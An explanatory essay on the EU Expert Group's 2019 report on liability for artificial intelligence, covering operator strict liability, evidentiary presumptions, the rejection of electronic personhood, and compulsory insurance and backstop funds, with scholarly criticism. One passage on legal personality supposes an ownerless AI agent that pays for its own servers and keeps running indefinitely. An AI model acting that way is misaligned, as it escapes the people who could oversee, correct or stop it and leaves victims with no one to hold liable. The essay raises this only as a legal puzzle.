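# The EU Expert Group's 2019 report on liability for artificial intelligence: operator liability, legal personality and compensation funds

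## Who wrote the report and what they were asked

*Liability for Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Digital Technologies* (2019) is a report on who should pay when artificial intelligence or a similar technology injures people or damages their property. It was written by the New Technologies Formation of the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies, an independent body that the European Commission, the EU's executive, had set up to advise it. The expert group used "emerging digital technologies" to mean AI, the Internet of Things (everyday objects connected to networks), distributed ledgers such as blockchains, and similar technologies.

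The report has 34 key findings, and three of its conclusions matter most to an injured person. If a technology may typically cause significant harm to others, as a drone over a busy street may, its operator should pay for that harm even if the operator did nothing wrong. The operator is whoever controls the risk of running the technology and benefits from running it. AI systems do not need to become legal persons that are themselves liable, since existing people and companies can answer for the harm. Compensation funds should have a small role, which is to pay the victims of unidentified or uninsured technology where the law requires operators to take out insurance.

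### From a resolution on robots to a group of experts

The report grew out of *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, a resolution the European Parliament adopted on 16 February 2017. In it, members of Parliament requested a directive, a type of EU law that each member state then writes into its own national law. They were worried about robots that learn. They reasoned that existing rules work when someone can trace a robot's actions to a particular maker, owner or user who could have foreseen and avoided them, but that there may be no such person when a robot learns from its own experience.

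MEPs asked the Commission to study possible solutions, including compulsory insurance for some categories of robot, a compensation fund and, "in the long run", a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated machines, which would have to compensate for the damage they caused. The last idea proved highly controversial, although MEPs also placed responsibility, at least for the present, with a human and not a robot in the same resolution. The resolution passed by 396 votes to 123, with 85 abstentions. The Commission did not have to follow it, but had to give reasons if it refused, according to EU Reporter's *Robots and artificial intelligence MEPs call for EU wide liability rules* (2017).

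The Commission replied in May 2017 that it would study the matter further. The National Law Review reported that the Commission had already begun to evaluate the EU's directive on defective products and would also look into liability based on who creates a risk or who can best manage it. The Commission turned down the new robotics agency that Parliament had wanted. The directive on robots that Parliament had requested did not follow either, and Montagnani and Cavallo (2021), in *Liability and Emerging Digital Technologies*, described that request as "so far disregarded".

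The expert group followed in March 2018 and had two formations. According to CLEPA's *The European Commission has launched a call for experts*, a notice from the car suppliers' association, one would advise on the defective products directive, and the other, the New Technologies Formation, would help develop principles for adapting EU and national law more widely. The second formation wrote the report.

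It had sixteen members from eleven countries then in the EU. Maria Lillà Montagnani, the first of the two authors just quoted, was one of them. Another, Ugo Pagallo, had published on the legal status of AI systems. Three more, Ernst Karner, Bernhard Koch and Christiane Wendehorst, later reprinted the report in a book beside two further studies that the Commission had called for, as the preface by Geistfeld, Karner and colleagues records. The formation first met in June 2018 and held nine more meetings up to May 2019. With the help of technical experts, the members worked through six use cases:

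- autonomous cars
- smart homes
- blockchain and other distributed ledgers
- autonomous healthcare applications
- algorithmic decisions in finance and other sectors
- drones

The Commission asked the Expert Group whether existing liability rules still suited the new technologies, and whether those rules gave investors enough stability and users enough trust for the technologies to spread. The members could recommend changes that went beyond existing national and EU laws, but they had to keep to liability outside contract. Their task included, for example, a passer-by's claim against the owner of a drone that fell on her. Contractual duties, such as what a cloud company owes its customers, came in only as background. Product safety rules and technical standards were outside their task.

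The report was published on 21 November 2019 and is not binding. A notice at the front attributes its views to the authors alone. Dirk Staudenmayer, who headed the contract law unit in the Commission's justice department, told Parliament's Legal Affairs committee the following January that the report was not the Commission's official line and that the Commission did not yet have a position. *Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, a note of the meeting by the industry association Eurosmart, records his remarks.

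### One accident under the older law

If a bakery's delivery van with no AI hits a cyclist and breaks her leg, she has several possible claims, and all of them reappear in the expert group's scheme.

If the driver was reading a message at the wheel, he was negligent, so he is liable for fault and has to compensate the cyclist. Lawyers call him a tortfeasor, a person legally responsible for harm to another outside any contract. The cyclist has to prove what a careful driver would have done, that this driver fell short of it, and that his lapse caused her injury.

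She would probably rather sue the bakery, which has more money. Vicarious liability makes one person liable for harm done by a helper, such as an employee. Its scope varies by country. Some legal systems hold the employer liable whenever the helper acted under its direction and for its benefit. Under the German Civil Code, an employer can avoid liability by showing that it chose and supervised the helper with due care. An employer is liable under the Austrian code only if the helper was unfit for the work or the employer knew the helper was dangerous.

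In many member states the cyclist does not have to prove negligence. German road traffic law, for example, makes the keeper of a vehicle strictly liable, so she needs to show only that the van's operation injured her. Legislators began writing such rules in the 19th century for activities they wanted to permit even though care could not remove all the risk. The rules came to cover railways, motor vehicles, power lines and nuclear plants. In exchange, the statutes often cap what the liable person owes. Coverage has gaps even for cars, since Malta relied on fault for traffic accidents in general and Spain relied on it for damage to property.

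Under the EU's Product Liability Directive of 1985, the producer of a defective product, such as a car with faulty brakes, has to compensate people for injury and for damage to consumer property, whether or not the producer was careless. The victim must prove the damage, the defect and the link between them. Montagnani and Cavallo think this burden is so heavy that the regime is more a "watered-down version of negligence liability" than a truly strict one. Most member states also allowed producers a development risk defence for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time.

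In practice the bakery's motor insurer pays the cyclist. The insurer may then have recourse against the producer, which is the right to recover its payment from another party responsible for the harm. The expert group noted that product liability for vehicles usually matters only at this later stage, after the victim has been paid.

By 2019 EU law had harmonised little of this. The claim against the producer rested on the 1985 directive, and another directive required vehicle owners to insure their liability. The insurance directive did not determine who is liable for an accident, so national law governed the driver's fault, the bakery's vicarious liability and the keeper's strict liability. The EU also had common rules on compensation for breaches of data protection and competition law, and a regulation for deciding which country's law governs a cross-border claim. Hardly any member state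 had liability rules written for AI. The exceptions mostly concerned trials of automated vehicles. Italy, for instance, required anyone who wanted to test one on public roads to prove they had sufficient insurance.

### Why proof becomes harder

The report's first illustration is a smoke detector in a smart home that fails to sound the alarm. It is easy to prove that the alarm stayed silent. An expert can open the device and see whether bad wiring was the cause, but to find an error in the firmware, the software built into the device, someone has to analyse the code and work out whether it suited the hardware.

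The group then considered a harder case, in which a machine-learning system may have written or modified the suspect algorithm using data collected since it went into operation. Several updates, possibly from companies other than the original producer, may also have changed the code, so the victim needs expert help even to find out whom to sue. She has to pay for that help before she knows whether she will win, so a person with a modest loss may sensibly give up.

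If she goes to court, the result is usually all or nothing. Judges in most continental countries require near certainty, or at least a high degree of probability, to accept that a defendant caused the harm. In common-law countries, anything above 50 per cent is enough. If an expert puts the chance of a firmware error at 60 per cent, the claimant might therefore win in Ireland and lose in most of the EU. Courts can soften this by accepting that an outcome is typical of a certain kind of failure, without proof of every link in the chain, or by holding missing log files against the party in charge of them. The group could not say how far judges would do this for victims of AI.

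Finding [1] lists seven features of the new technologies that trouble liability law:

- Complexity: many parts, and many companies, interact in one product or service.
- Opacity: people can test what an algorithm does but often cannot understand why.
- Openness: the product is never finished, because it depends on later updates and on other systems.
- Autonomy: the system works with little or no human supervision and may alter its own algorithms.
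- Predictability, or really the lack of it: the system meets new situations with reactions that nobody programmed.
- Data-drivenness: it relies on outside information, which may be wrong or missing.
- Vulnerability: the connections that let in updates and data also let in attackers.

None of these is wholly new, and the group concedes in finding [2] that each may be a matter of degree, but it claimed that together they disrupt the law. The older kinds of claim run into different problems. To find fault, a court needs a standard of proper conduct, and no settled standard existed for self-learning systems. A developer may have used the best knowledge available at launch and still have released a system that later produced a harmful decision. The 1985 directive looks at a product as it was when it entered the market, which rules out claims about anything the producer adds in a later update,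 and lawyers disagreed about whether software counted as a product at all. Strict liability works best for these cases because the victim has to show only that the risk in question came about, but it was almost unknown in Europe for operating software.

### Why the group wanted adjustments

The law leaves a loss with the person who suffers it unless there is a good reason to move it to someone else. Finding [3] lists three ways in which existing law may fail.

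The wrong person may end up bearing the loss. The owner of an ordinary car decides when and how to drive it and maintains it, so it makes sense for the owner to pay. The owner of a self-driving car picks the destination, but the producer's algorithms determine the route and speed, and the producer maintains the car. It may then make more sense for the producer to pay.

The law may also treat victims in equivalent situations differently. If a hospital's AI-based surgical robot injures a patient through an unforeseeable malfunction, and the staff took every possible care, the patient may get nothing. But the hospital would have had to pay under national rules on vicarious liability if a doctor it employed had made a comparable mistake. The group called the idea behind this comparison functional equivalence. It is perhaps the most persuasive part of the diagnosis, because it does not depend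 on any view about how dangerous AI is. The remaining failure, shown by the smoke detector example, is that a victim may have a good claim but be unable to afford to prove it.

The group found that the laws of the member states gave victims at least basic protection. It asked for adjustments, because the technologies and their risks were too diverse for any single solution (finding [4]). Comparable risks should come under similar rules (finding [5]). Fault liability, strict liability for risks and strict liability for defective products should continue side by side (finding [6]). This often means that a victim can sue more than one person, and those people then divide the compensation between them through recourse claims. Contracts and other compensation schemes may already cover some victims, and legislators should check this before they change liability law (finding [7]). For example, a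 factory worker hurt by an industrial robot may have a claim under a workers' compensation scheme.

Bertolini and Episcopo (2021), in *The Expert Group's Report on Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, argue that the group rejected one-size-fits-all rules but then came close to proposing them, because the only real division in its scheme is between high-risk and low-risk technology. In their view, "AI and other emerging technologies" is not a class that a law can sensibly address. What people call AI changes from year to year, and the designers of a robotic prosthesis do not even want autonomy, which the group treated as typical of these technologies. Bertolini and Episcopo want legislators to regulate one class of application at a time, as the EU already does with drones.

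The list of use cases partly supports their view, since a blockchain and a delivery drone have very little in common. They also accept that the scope was broad because the Commission had asked about new technologies in general. Finding [5] offers a partial answer, because a rule that follows the size of the risk does not need a definition of AI, though it does need a workable test of which risks are large enough.

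## Strict liability for operators, and why the AI system is not the one who pays

In finding [9], the expert group considered strict liability appropriate for technologies that may typically cause significant harm, for example when people operate them in non-private places. Whether harm is significant depends on the combination of how often it may happen and how severe it may be. A rare catastrophe can therefore count, and presumably so can a moderate injury that happens often.

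Under the group's principle of similar rules for comparable risks, a new technology should carry strict liability only if its danger is comparable to one that already does, such as motor traffic. In 2019 that mainly meant things that move about in public, such as vehicles and drones. The members had in mind objects above a certain weight and speed, such as AI-driven delivery or cleaning robots, but gave no figures for either. Strict liability would not normally apply to smart home appliances.

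One of the report's examples is a robot that carries heavy parts inside a factory. Its sensors malfunction, and it leaves the building and hits a passer-by on the street. National rules on motor vehicles may not cover such a machine. The group wanted the passer-by to recover damages from the factory anyway, without having to prove that the company or anyone on its staff was at fault. The case for strict liability is weaker for a robot that stays in one place on the factory floor, because few people come near it and workers' compensation already protects the staff who do.

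The hospital's surgical robot is also stationary, and patients usually have a contract with the hospital, so the group doubted that strict liability was appropriate. An unforeseeable malfunction could still leave a patient without compensation, so finding [18] extends vicarious liability to machines that do the work of human helpers. The hospital would be liable for the robot to the same extent as for a human helper.

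Vicarious liability usually requires that the helper did something wrong, so a court needs a standard for judging the robot's performance. Under Finding [19], that standard is the one for humans until machines are better than people at preventing harm, and comparable technology on the market after that. A robot that makes a cut twice as long as a surgeon would have made clearly fails the human standard. If the cut is shorter than a surgeon's but longer than the best robots', the court has to ask whether the hospital should have bought a better robot, as it might ask about an X-ray machine. The members called this the most convincing answer but did not reach a final conclusion.

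Finding [18] also fits awkwardly with some national laws, because it leaves each country's rules on vicarious liability as they are. German law has a rule that excuses careful employers, so treating AI like human staff would seem to excuse a careful hospital too, at least outside contract. Yet the group wrote that the hospital in its example should be liable "in any case".

Operators of any technology, however harmless, would still be liable for fault. Finding [16] requires them to choose a suitable system, monitor it and maintain it. A retailer that keeps flying delivery drones through a forecast storm may be liable both strictly and for fault if one falls on a passer-by. The fault claim is useful to the passer-by if a statute caps strict-liability damages.

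Bertolini and Episcopo argue that the line between high and low risk is circular, because the group did not specify how severe or how frequent the harm has to be. A doctor who uses diagnostic software might learn which standard of liability applied only from a judge, after a patient had been hurt. A legislator could prevent this by listing the high-risk technologies, but the list would make the definition unnecessary. They also see no reason for the standard to depend on whether a technology is used in a public place, since a smart-home device can burn down a private house and kill guests who never accepted the risk. Weight and speed do not help classify the risk of software that trades securities or diagnoses illness.

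The group can answer some of these criticisms. Finding [9] mentions non-private places only as an example, and the guests' families could still sue the producer if the device was defective. Strict liability in Europe typically covers physical harm and not purely financial loss, which may be why trading software is not among the candidates. Diagnostic software is a better counterexample, since it can injure people but has no weight or speed. The critics who call the test circular seem right that it gives a judge little guidance. It works better as advice to a legislator deciding what to put on a list.

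### Who the operator is

Finding [10] places strict liability on the operator, who is identified by two tests, control and benefit. The group preferred "operator" to "owner", "user" and "keeper" because control over the new technologies can be divided. Someone who only switches a machine on has some control, because doing so exposes other people to its risks, and someone who enters a destination or sets a robot's next task has more. But as systems become more autonomous, both have less influence over the details, and a company that keeps updating the algorithms may have more influence than either.

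In the group's example of a privately owned self-driving car, the owner is the frontend operator. The backend operator is the company that supplies cloud navigation, updates the maps and software, and decides when the car needs maintenance, whether or not it also produced the car. This company also benefits from the car's operation, through the data the car generates, fees or the original price. In a robotaxi service, one company may be both operators.

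If there are two operators, the one with more control over the risk is strictly liable under finding [11]. Benefit helps to identify who is an operator, but it is too hard to measure to be used to choose between two of them. The members thought that the frontend operator would very often have more control. The backend operator is liable instead when it keeps so much continuous control that it is in the best position to reduce and insure the risk, even though it has sold the car.

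The group wanted legislators to settle in advance which operator is liable, so that a victim would not have to work it out after a crash. For highly automated cars, the law could place liability on the provider that runs the system and enters the car in the national registry. That provider would take out the insurance and recover the premiums through its fees. If several companies provided backend services for a car, one of them would have to be designated as the responsible operator.

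The members also discussed at length whether to make the producer strictly liable for the car's operation. The arguments for it were that malfunctioning technology will replace human error as the main cause of accidents, and that the producer can prevent malfunctions at the lowest cost. The arguments against it were that the owner still decides when, where and why to use the car and directly benefits from the trip, and that the producer would add the cost of insurance to the price, so owners would pay for it anyway. But if owners pay under either rule, the choice should depend on who can prevent accidents, and for a highly automated car that is usually a company.

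According to finding [12], legislators may also have to revise the defences to strict liability. Several national traffic laws assume that there is a driver, or excuse accidents that were unavoidable. Neither works well when the person in the driving seat is more like a passenger.

Li, Faure and Havu (2022), in *Liability Rules for AI-Related Harm*, test the scheme against the economics of accidents, which separates how carefully people act from how much they do. A driver, for example, can reduce accidents by driving more carefully or by driving less. Fault liability encourages only care, because careful drivers pay nothing however much they drive. Strict liability encourages both, because the liable person also pays for accidents that care did not prevent. It can also discourage useful activities, so Li, Faure and Havu would reserve it for people whose level of activity matters a great deal.

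On this basis, Li and colleagues would make developers and backend operators strictly liable whatever the application, because their decisions shape the risk of the whole system. Frontend operators would normally be liable only for fault, but would be strictly liable if they had substantial control and could cause significant harm. Li and colleagues object to finding [11], which places strict liability on only one operator, because a backend company is always best placed to prevent the losses its own service causes, however much control the owner has. Both therefore need an incentive to prevent losses.

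Bertolini and Episcopo make nearly the opposite complaint. Because product liability continues alongside the new rule, the victim of a self-driving car might face a producer, a backend operator, an owner and a driver, and might end up suing the owner, who has the least money. They want the law to name one party whom every victim can sue first. Bertolini's (2025) study for the European Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, again recommends making a single operator strictly liable for high-risk systems.

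The group's proposal for highly automated cars comes close to this, since the victim would claim from the registered provider. The provider could then seek recourse from others who contributed to the risk. Recourse also partly answers the economists' objection, but it requires proof that another party was responsible. A backend company that was not at fault and had not produced anything defective might pay nothing if the owner had more control.

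### What producers remain liable for

Producers would stay strictly liable for defective products, including software (finding [13]). As long as they control the updates, they would also be liable for defects that appear after sale, including those caused by a faulty update or the lack of one needed to keep the product safe (finding [14]). If it would be disproportionately difficult or expensive for the victim to prove a defect, the producer would have to prove there was none (finding [15]). Producers would also have to design and describe their products so that operators can use them safely, and monitor them after sale (finding [17]).

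The group wanted to abolish the development risk defence for these technologies. It thought producers should bear the risk that a self-learning system develops in unforeseen ways, because they know about that risk when they sell the system. Li and colleagues disagree and would limit strict liability to risks that a developer can predict from current scientific knowledge, because liability for anything else prevents few accidents and may deter useful products. They see compensation for unpredictable harm as a separate problem that legislators could solve outside liability law, which would leave victims dependent on a scheme that does not yet exist.

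### How the rules of proof help the victim

Even under strict liability, the victim has to prove what caused her harm (finding [25]). The group proposed several exceptions for cases where she cannot reasonably be expected to.

Under finding [20], producers would have to build in logging where it is proportionate and the records are typically essential for explaining an accident. This would cover self-driving cars, because crashes are frequent and severe and the equipment adds little to the price, but not a talking doll, which would have to record children's conversations. If the records are missing, or the defendant withholds them, the court would presume that they would have supported the victim's case (finding [22]). In the group's example, two self-driving cars collide after exchanging signals about which should enter a lane first. One owner refuses to release her car's data, so the court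 presumes that her car signalled the other to go and then went first itself. If the car never recorded the data, she still has to pay but can recover the money from the producer (finding [23]).

A breach of safety rules also shifts the burden of proof (finding [24]). If hackers enter a home network in a way typical of insecure household devices, and the victim shows that her smart kettle broke the cybersecurity rules, the kettle's producer has to prove that another device was responsible.

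Finding [26] covers accidents with several possible causes. Suppose a retailer's small delivery robot injures a pedestrian and nobody can establish why. The robot may have been defective from the start, the retailer may have missed an update, or an employee may have overloaded it. A hacker may have manipulated it, teenagers may have jumped on it, or a tile may have fallen off a roof. A court attributes the first three possible causes to the retailer and puts their probabilities at 25, 20 and 20 per cent. No single cause is more likely than not, so the pedestrian could lose under ordinary rules. On the group's approach, because the three add up to 65 per cent, the retailer would have to prove that none of them caused the accident.

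In another example, several companies have supplied parts of one system: a burglar alarm from one company works within a smart home system from a second, on a platform run by a third. The alarm fails to alert the police during a burglary. The homeowner can rule out the installer and outside causes but cannot tell which of the three companies was responsible. Under finding [29], the three form a "commercial and technological unit", and she can claim the whole loss from any of them. Joint marketing, technical interdependence and how specifically the parts are made for each other help show that such a unit exists (finding [30]). An ordinary internet provider would not belong to it, because the system works with any connection. Without this rule, companies might split their products into separate components to hide who caused what.

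Bertolini and Episcopo doubt that this is enough. A company can avoid the presumption by handing over its logs, but the victim then has to pay an engineer to find and interpret the relevant entries. People with small claims will give up. The group anticipated part of this problem. It wanted companies to disclose data in a readable format, and finding [26] lets a court ease the burden of proof when the victim cannot understand the data. But the court weighs this as one of six factors, so victims cannot know before they sue whether it will help them. For some technologies, Bertolini and Episcopo would prefer the law to presume both the defect and the causal link, and require the company to disprove them.

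### The argument against legal personality

According to finding [8], the law does not need to make the machine itself liable, even though the responsible person can be hard to find. Parliament had suggested doing so with its "electronic persons". Legal personality does not have to include all the rights of a human being or even of a company, and in theory it could consist only of duties. But an electronic person without assets could not compensate a victim.

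The group illustrated the resulting dilemma with a fully autonomous car that is liable in place of its operator. Someone has to give the car assets or pay for its insurance, and it is not obvious who. If the car has €200,000 and causes €2 million of harm, its legal personality in effect caps liability, and the victims have a strong incentive to pursue whoever benefits from the car. Courts would then face attempts at "piercing the electronic veil", similar to creditors' attempts to reach the owners behind a company. If instead the car can pay as much as existing liability and insurance rules would provide, its legal personality is a formality that leaves the victims no better off.

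The group added that if existing people and companies could not be held responsible for some kind of harm, new laws directed at individuals would be better than creating a new kind of legal person. This finding concerns only liability. The group took no position on, for example, whether company law should one day let an AI system sit on a board.

Bertolini and Episcopo accept that legal personality is probably wrong for many AI applications but object to ruling it out for all of them. They compare it to a company's legal personality. A particular class of machine could be required to register, hold a minimum amount of capital and perhaps carry insurance. Its builders and operators would own shares in it and receive its earnings and bear its losses in proportion. Victims would have one obvious party to sue. This fairly challenges the claim that a well-funded electronic person changes nothing,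 because suing might become simpler even if the money available to victims stayed the same. The expert group can reply that a registered and insured operator would simplify claims just as well.

Much recent scholarship repeats the concern about assets. Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, calls a claim against a self-driving car that owns nothing an "empty formality" and warns that manufacturers could use such a car to avoid paying. He prefers strict duties of oversight and mandatory financial security. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) mentions compulsory insurance as a possible safeguard but notes that it would require substantial changes to existing law. *Operational Agency* (2026) proposes rules of evidence for tracing an AI system's conduct back to the people whose choices it carries out, which is closer to the group's own approach. According to *Law at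 the Speed of AI* (2026), no AI system had become a legal person by November 2026.

The most serious challenge to finding [8] concerns prevention. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose an "algorithmic corporation" that AI agents would run and identifiable humans would own. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued, and it would act only through a secure digital certificate, so every action could be traced to its owners. They argue that liability for humans is insufficient because the people behind an AI agent may be abroad, dead or unable to pay, and cannot supervise each of its decisions. They compare holding only humans liable to a legal system in which employers were liable for their employees' wrongs but the employees never were.

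Arbel and colleagues' mechanism relies on AI agents needing money and computing power, whatever their goals are. A corporation that pays damages has less of both, so the agents running it have a reason to avoid causing harm. If that is right, an electronic person with enough assets is more than a formality, because the risk of losing them changes how it behaves. *Law at the Speed of AI* argues instead that the law cannot readily enforce duties against something with no humanlike body or feelings for a penalty to affect. Arbel and colleagues would answer that a penalty only has to obstruct an agent's goals, and they have built a simulation in which language models respond to changing legal incentives.

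The expert group did not consider this argument, and wrote only that there was "currently" no need for legal personality. But the first half of the dilemma still applies to the algorithmic corporation. Its human owners could be liable where they could reasonably have prevented the harm. If they had been careful and the corporation had too little money, the victim would not be fully compensated.

Finding [8] is least convincing for an AI agent that has no identifiable owner. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) describes an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and could keep running indefinitely. It compares the agent to a ship, which a court can seize and sell to pay a judgment when the shipowner does not appear. Such an agent may have no operator to sue, in which case the victim would have to turn to a compensation fund under the group's scheme. Legal personality could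 give her a claim against the agent itself, although the claim would be worth only as much as the assets a court could reach.

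## Compulsory insurance and the fund behind it

An injured person can win a case against an operator and still get nothing if the operator has no money. The last two findings of the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies, [33] on compulsory liability insurance and [34] on compensation funds, address this possibility in little more than two pages.

### When the law should require insurance

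Under finding [33], the case for compulsory insurance is stronger the more frequent or severe the possible harm is, and the less likely operators are to be able to compensate victims themselves. For example, a logistics company with a thousand delivery drones may cause an accident every month and pay for each one out of its revenue, while a single accident may bankrupt a start-up with three drones.

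Statutes that impose strict liability often require insurance as well. Lawyers usually explain that this protects victims if the operator is insolvent. Economists such as Michael Faure, whom the group cites, stress the effect on the operator. A company that owns €50,000 and could cause €1 million of harm can lose only €50,000, so it has too little reason to be careful. If it has to buy insurance, it pays for the whole risk through the premium.

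The group did not want legislators to require insurance for an activity automatically. Some operators can pay compensation without insurance, and insurers may not cover some risks. Insurers calculate premiums from past claims, and a new technology has few or none. If the law requires proof of insurance to operate a technology and every insurer refuses to cover it, the requirement keeps the technology off the market, even though the legislator only meant to protect its victims.

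The group offered two partial remedies. The first is a cap on liability, which the legislator would adjust regularly, so that an insurer knows the most it can lose. But a victim whose loss exceeds the cap would have to bear the rest, unless she could also prove fault or a defect. The second is to accept other financial security, such as a bank guarantee, in place of insurance. According to a footnote, private insurance may not be enough for extremely high or catastrophic losses, and the state may have to share the risk, as it has with nuclear power plants in the United States. The group did not say which uses of AI might need such an arrangement.

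The Expert Group did not list the technologies that should carry compulsory insurance. It noted that insurers consider some sectors particularly suitable, including transport, hazardous activities and industries that can cause serious injury or environmental damage. Its main evidence that compulsory insurance can work came from motor traffic. For comparable risks, it thought victims should perhaps be able to claim directly from the insurer, as they can after a car accident.

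Luik and Kinkar (2025) point out in *Artificial Intelligence and Non-Contractual Liability* that EU law guarantees this direct claim only for motor insurance. Lithuania allows it for all liability insurance, but Latvia does not. This is one reason they want motor insurance to cover the new risks of self-driving cars and oppose separate compulsory policies for hacking or producers' liability. Another reason is that a liability insurer never owes more than the person it insures, so if the development risk defence protects a car maker, its insurer pays nothing. This objection would no longer apply if legislators abolished the defence, as the expert group wanted.

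The group also wrote that the insurer should have recourse against "the tortfeasor". The term probably refers mainly to others who contributed to the accident, such as the producer of a defective sensor, because an insured operator that had to repay its insurer would get little for its premium.

### The fund for unidentified and uninsured technology

Compulsory insurance does not help when an operator ignores the law or nobody can find out who the operator is. According to finding [34], compensation funds may protect people who are entitled to compensation under the liability rules but cannot get it.

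The explanation under the finding is narrower. The group saw no need for new kinds of fund, whether run by the state or another institution, if liability works properly. But wherever insurance is compulsory, it advised setting up a backstop fund to pay for damage caused by unidentified or uninsured technology. This advice is easy to miss because the report's executive summary recommends compulsory insurance without mentioning funds.

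The group's model was Article 10 of the Motor Insurance Directive, the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Directive 2009/103/EC* (2009). It requires each member state to set up or authorise a body that compensates people injured by uninsured vehicles or by vehicles that cannot be identified, as after a hit-and-run. The article does not specify who finances this body. In Germany, motor insurers contribute according to the number and type of vehicles they cover, so insured drivers probably end up paying for uninsured ones.

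The body must pay at least up to the limits of the compulsory insurance. The 2009 text set minimum cover for injuries at €1 million per victim or €5 million per claim, and for property damage at €1 million per claim, with adjustments for inflation. The minimums are now €1.3 million per injured person or €6.45 million per accident for injuries, and €1.3 million per accident for property damage.

A victim can apply directly to the body, which must give her a reasoned reply. Member states may limit its payment to what other sources, such as social security, do not cover. But the body may not require her to show that the liable person cannot or will not pay. If the body and an insurer disagree about which of them must pay, national law must designate one to pay her without delay, and the two settle the dispute afterwards.

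Member states may make two main exclusions. They may deny compensation to people who chose to get into the vehicle, if the body can prove they knew it was uninsured. They may also limit or exclude payment for property damage by an unidentified vehicle, because drivers who damaged their own property could fraudulently blame a stranger who drove away. The second exclusion does not apply if the body has paid for significant injuries in the same accident, though the property owner may then have to bear up to €500 of the damage.

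Member states can give the body recourse against whoever was responsible. According to the directive's preamble, the body is better placed than the victim to sue the liable party, so it pays her first and takes on the lawsuit. Somebody must still have been liable, because the directive defines an injured party as a person entitled to compensation.

In 2021 the European Parliament and Council amended the directive to require compensation for victims when a motor insurer goes bankrupt, which Article 10 had not covered. They also narrowed the definition of a vehicle to machines that have a top speed above 25 km/h, or that weigh more than 25 kg and have a top speed above 14 km/h. A delivery robot that moves at walking pace is therefore not a vehicle, however heavy it is. According to a recital in the amending directive, member states may still require insurance for such machines and let their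 victims claim from the compensation body, but EU law does not oblige them to.

### People injured by hackers

Hacking creates a different problem, because the robot may be known and insured when the hacker is neither. Luik and Kinkar argue that in most legal systems the driver of a hacked autonomous vehicle could plead force majeure, an outside event he could neither foresee nor prevent. This defence can succeed even against strict liability. They add that the defence assumes the hacking can be detected, although hackers usually hide it.

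If the operator of a hacked robot is not liable, the operator's insurer owes nothing. The backstop fund does not pay either, because the robot is identified and insured. The victim has a claim against the hacker but cannot sue unless she can find them.

The expert group therefore suggested a no-fault compensation scheme for cybercrime, equivalent to the existing schemes for violent crime. The Council of the European Union's *Council Directive 2004/80/EC* (2004) requires every member state to have a scheme that guarantees "fair and appropriate" compensation to victims of violent intentional crimes committed on its territory. It addresses the same difficulty, that offenders often have no money or the police cannot identify them. The state where the crime took place pays. A victim who lives in another member state can apply through an authority at home, which passes the application on.

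The group limited its suggestion to serious personal injuries and to cybercrimes equivalent to violent offences. A hacker who steers a robot into a pedestrian probably meets that test. It is less clear whether the test covers a hacker who disables a company's robots to extort a ransom and, without meaning to hurt anyone, causes one to roll into the road. The directive also ties payment to the place of the crime, so the new scheme would need a rule on which state pays when a hacker in one country injures someone in another. The safest choice for the victim would be the state where she was hurt, since nobody may ever learn where the hacker was.

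"Fair and appropriate" compensation does not have to cover the whole loss. The Dutch fund for victims of violence, for example, uses a list of injuries that sets a maximum payment for each.

Under EU motor insurance law, an insurer cannot refuse to compensate an injured third party on the ground that the driver had no permission to use the vehicle, although a member state may make the compensation body pay instead if the vehicle was stolen. A legislator could also copy these rules for robots and treat a hacker as an unauthorised driver. The victim could then claim from the insurer or the fund, up to the insured limit, and would not depend on crime compensation. This would go beyond the group's proposal, which took only Article 10 as its model.

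### One accident in six versions

Suppose a delivery robot knocks down a pedestrian. Her injuries cost her €198,000 and her broken laptop €2,000, a total of €200,000. Suppose also that the legislator has followed the group's advice, except where stated. Operators of these robots are strictly liable and must have insurance for at least €1 million, and a fund modelled on Article 10 covers damage caused by unidentified or uninsured robots.

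1. The operator is insured. The pedestrian proves that the robot caused her loss, and the insurer pays €200,000. She can claim from it directly if the legislator has adopted that rule too.
2. The operator has broken the law and has no insurance. The fund pays €200,000 and can try to recover the money from the operator.
3. The robot drives away and nobody can identify it. The fund pays for the injuries. Because they are significant, it must pay for the laptop as well, but may deduct up to €500. The pedestrian receives at least €199,500.
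4. An untraceable hacker took control of the robot. If national law does not accept hacking as a defence, the operator's insurer pays €200,000. If it does, only the proposed cybercrime scheme can help. It may pay less than €198,000 for the injuries, and it pays nothing for the laptop.
5. The operator is liable but bankrupt, and in this version the law did not require insurance. The pedestrian has to share what is left with the other creditors. If they receive ten cents for each euro owed, she gets €20,000.
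6. Nobody is liable. In this version, the legislator considered small, slow robots too harmless for strict liability. The operator chose, monitored and maintained the robot with care, the robot had no defect, and it performed as well as the law could expect. The pedestrian has to rely on health insurance, social security or her savings.

Finding [34] and its explanation lead to different results when the operator is bankrupt. The pedestrian is entitled to €200,000 but cannot collect it, which is the situation the finding describes. But the explanation recommends a fund only where insurance is compulsory, so she has no fund to claim from.

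This matters because of the reasons finding [33] gives for not requiring insurance. A legislator may have thought that operators could afford to pay compensation, and if it was wrong, the pedestrian may go uncompensated. Or it may have found that no insurer would cover the risk because the technology was too new for anyone to estimate its dangers. The pedestrian then has neither an insurer nor a fund to claim from. The group suggested that legislators could require some other security, but it did not recommend a fund for cases where that security ran out.

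A practical argument supports the narrower reading. When insurance is compulsory, the state can collect contributions to the fund from insurers. Otherwise, taxpayers or other operators have to pay for companies that kept too little money to cover their own accidents. The group did not make this argument, or acknowledge that its explanation was narrower than its finding.

The finding and the explanation both cover only people with a valid claim, so the backstop fund never pays when nobody is liable, however much money it has. The fund is also tied to compulsory insurance, so a victim of an AI agent with no identifiable owner could turn to it only if the law required insurance for agents of that kind and someone would have been liable for the harm.

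### Proposals for wider funds

In its 2017 resolution on robots, the European Parliament had asked the Commission to consider funds with a larger role. Paragraph 58 describes a backstop much like the group's, for cases without insurance cover, but paragraph 59 lists broader options. Option (b) is a fund that would do more than compensate for uninsured damage, though the resolution does not specify its other purposes. Under option (c), manufacturers, programmers, owners and users could limit their liability by paying into a fund. Option (d) leaves open whether there should be one fund for all smart robots or one for each category, and whether contributors should pay once, when a robot goes on sale, or throughout its life. Under option (e), each robot would have a number in an EU register, where anyone could look up its fund, who paid into it and how far it covered damage to property.

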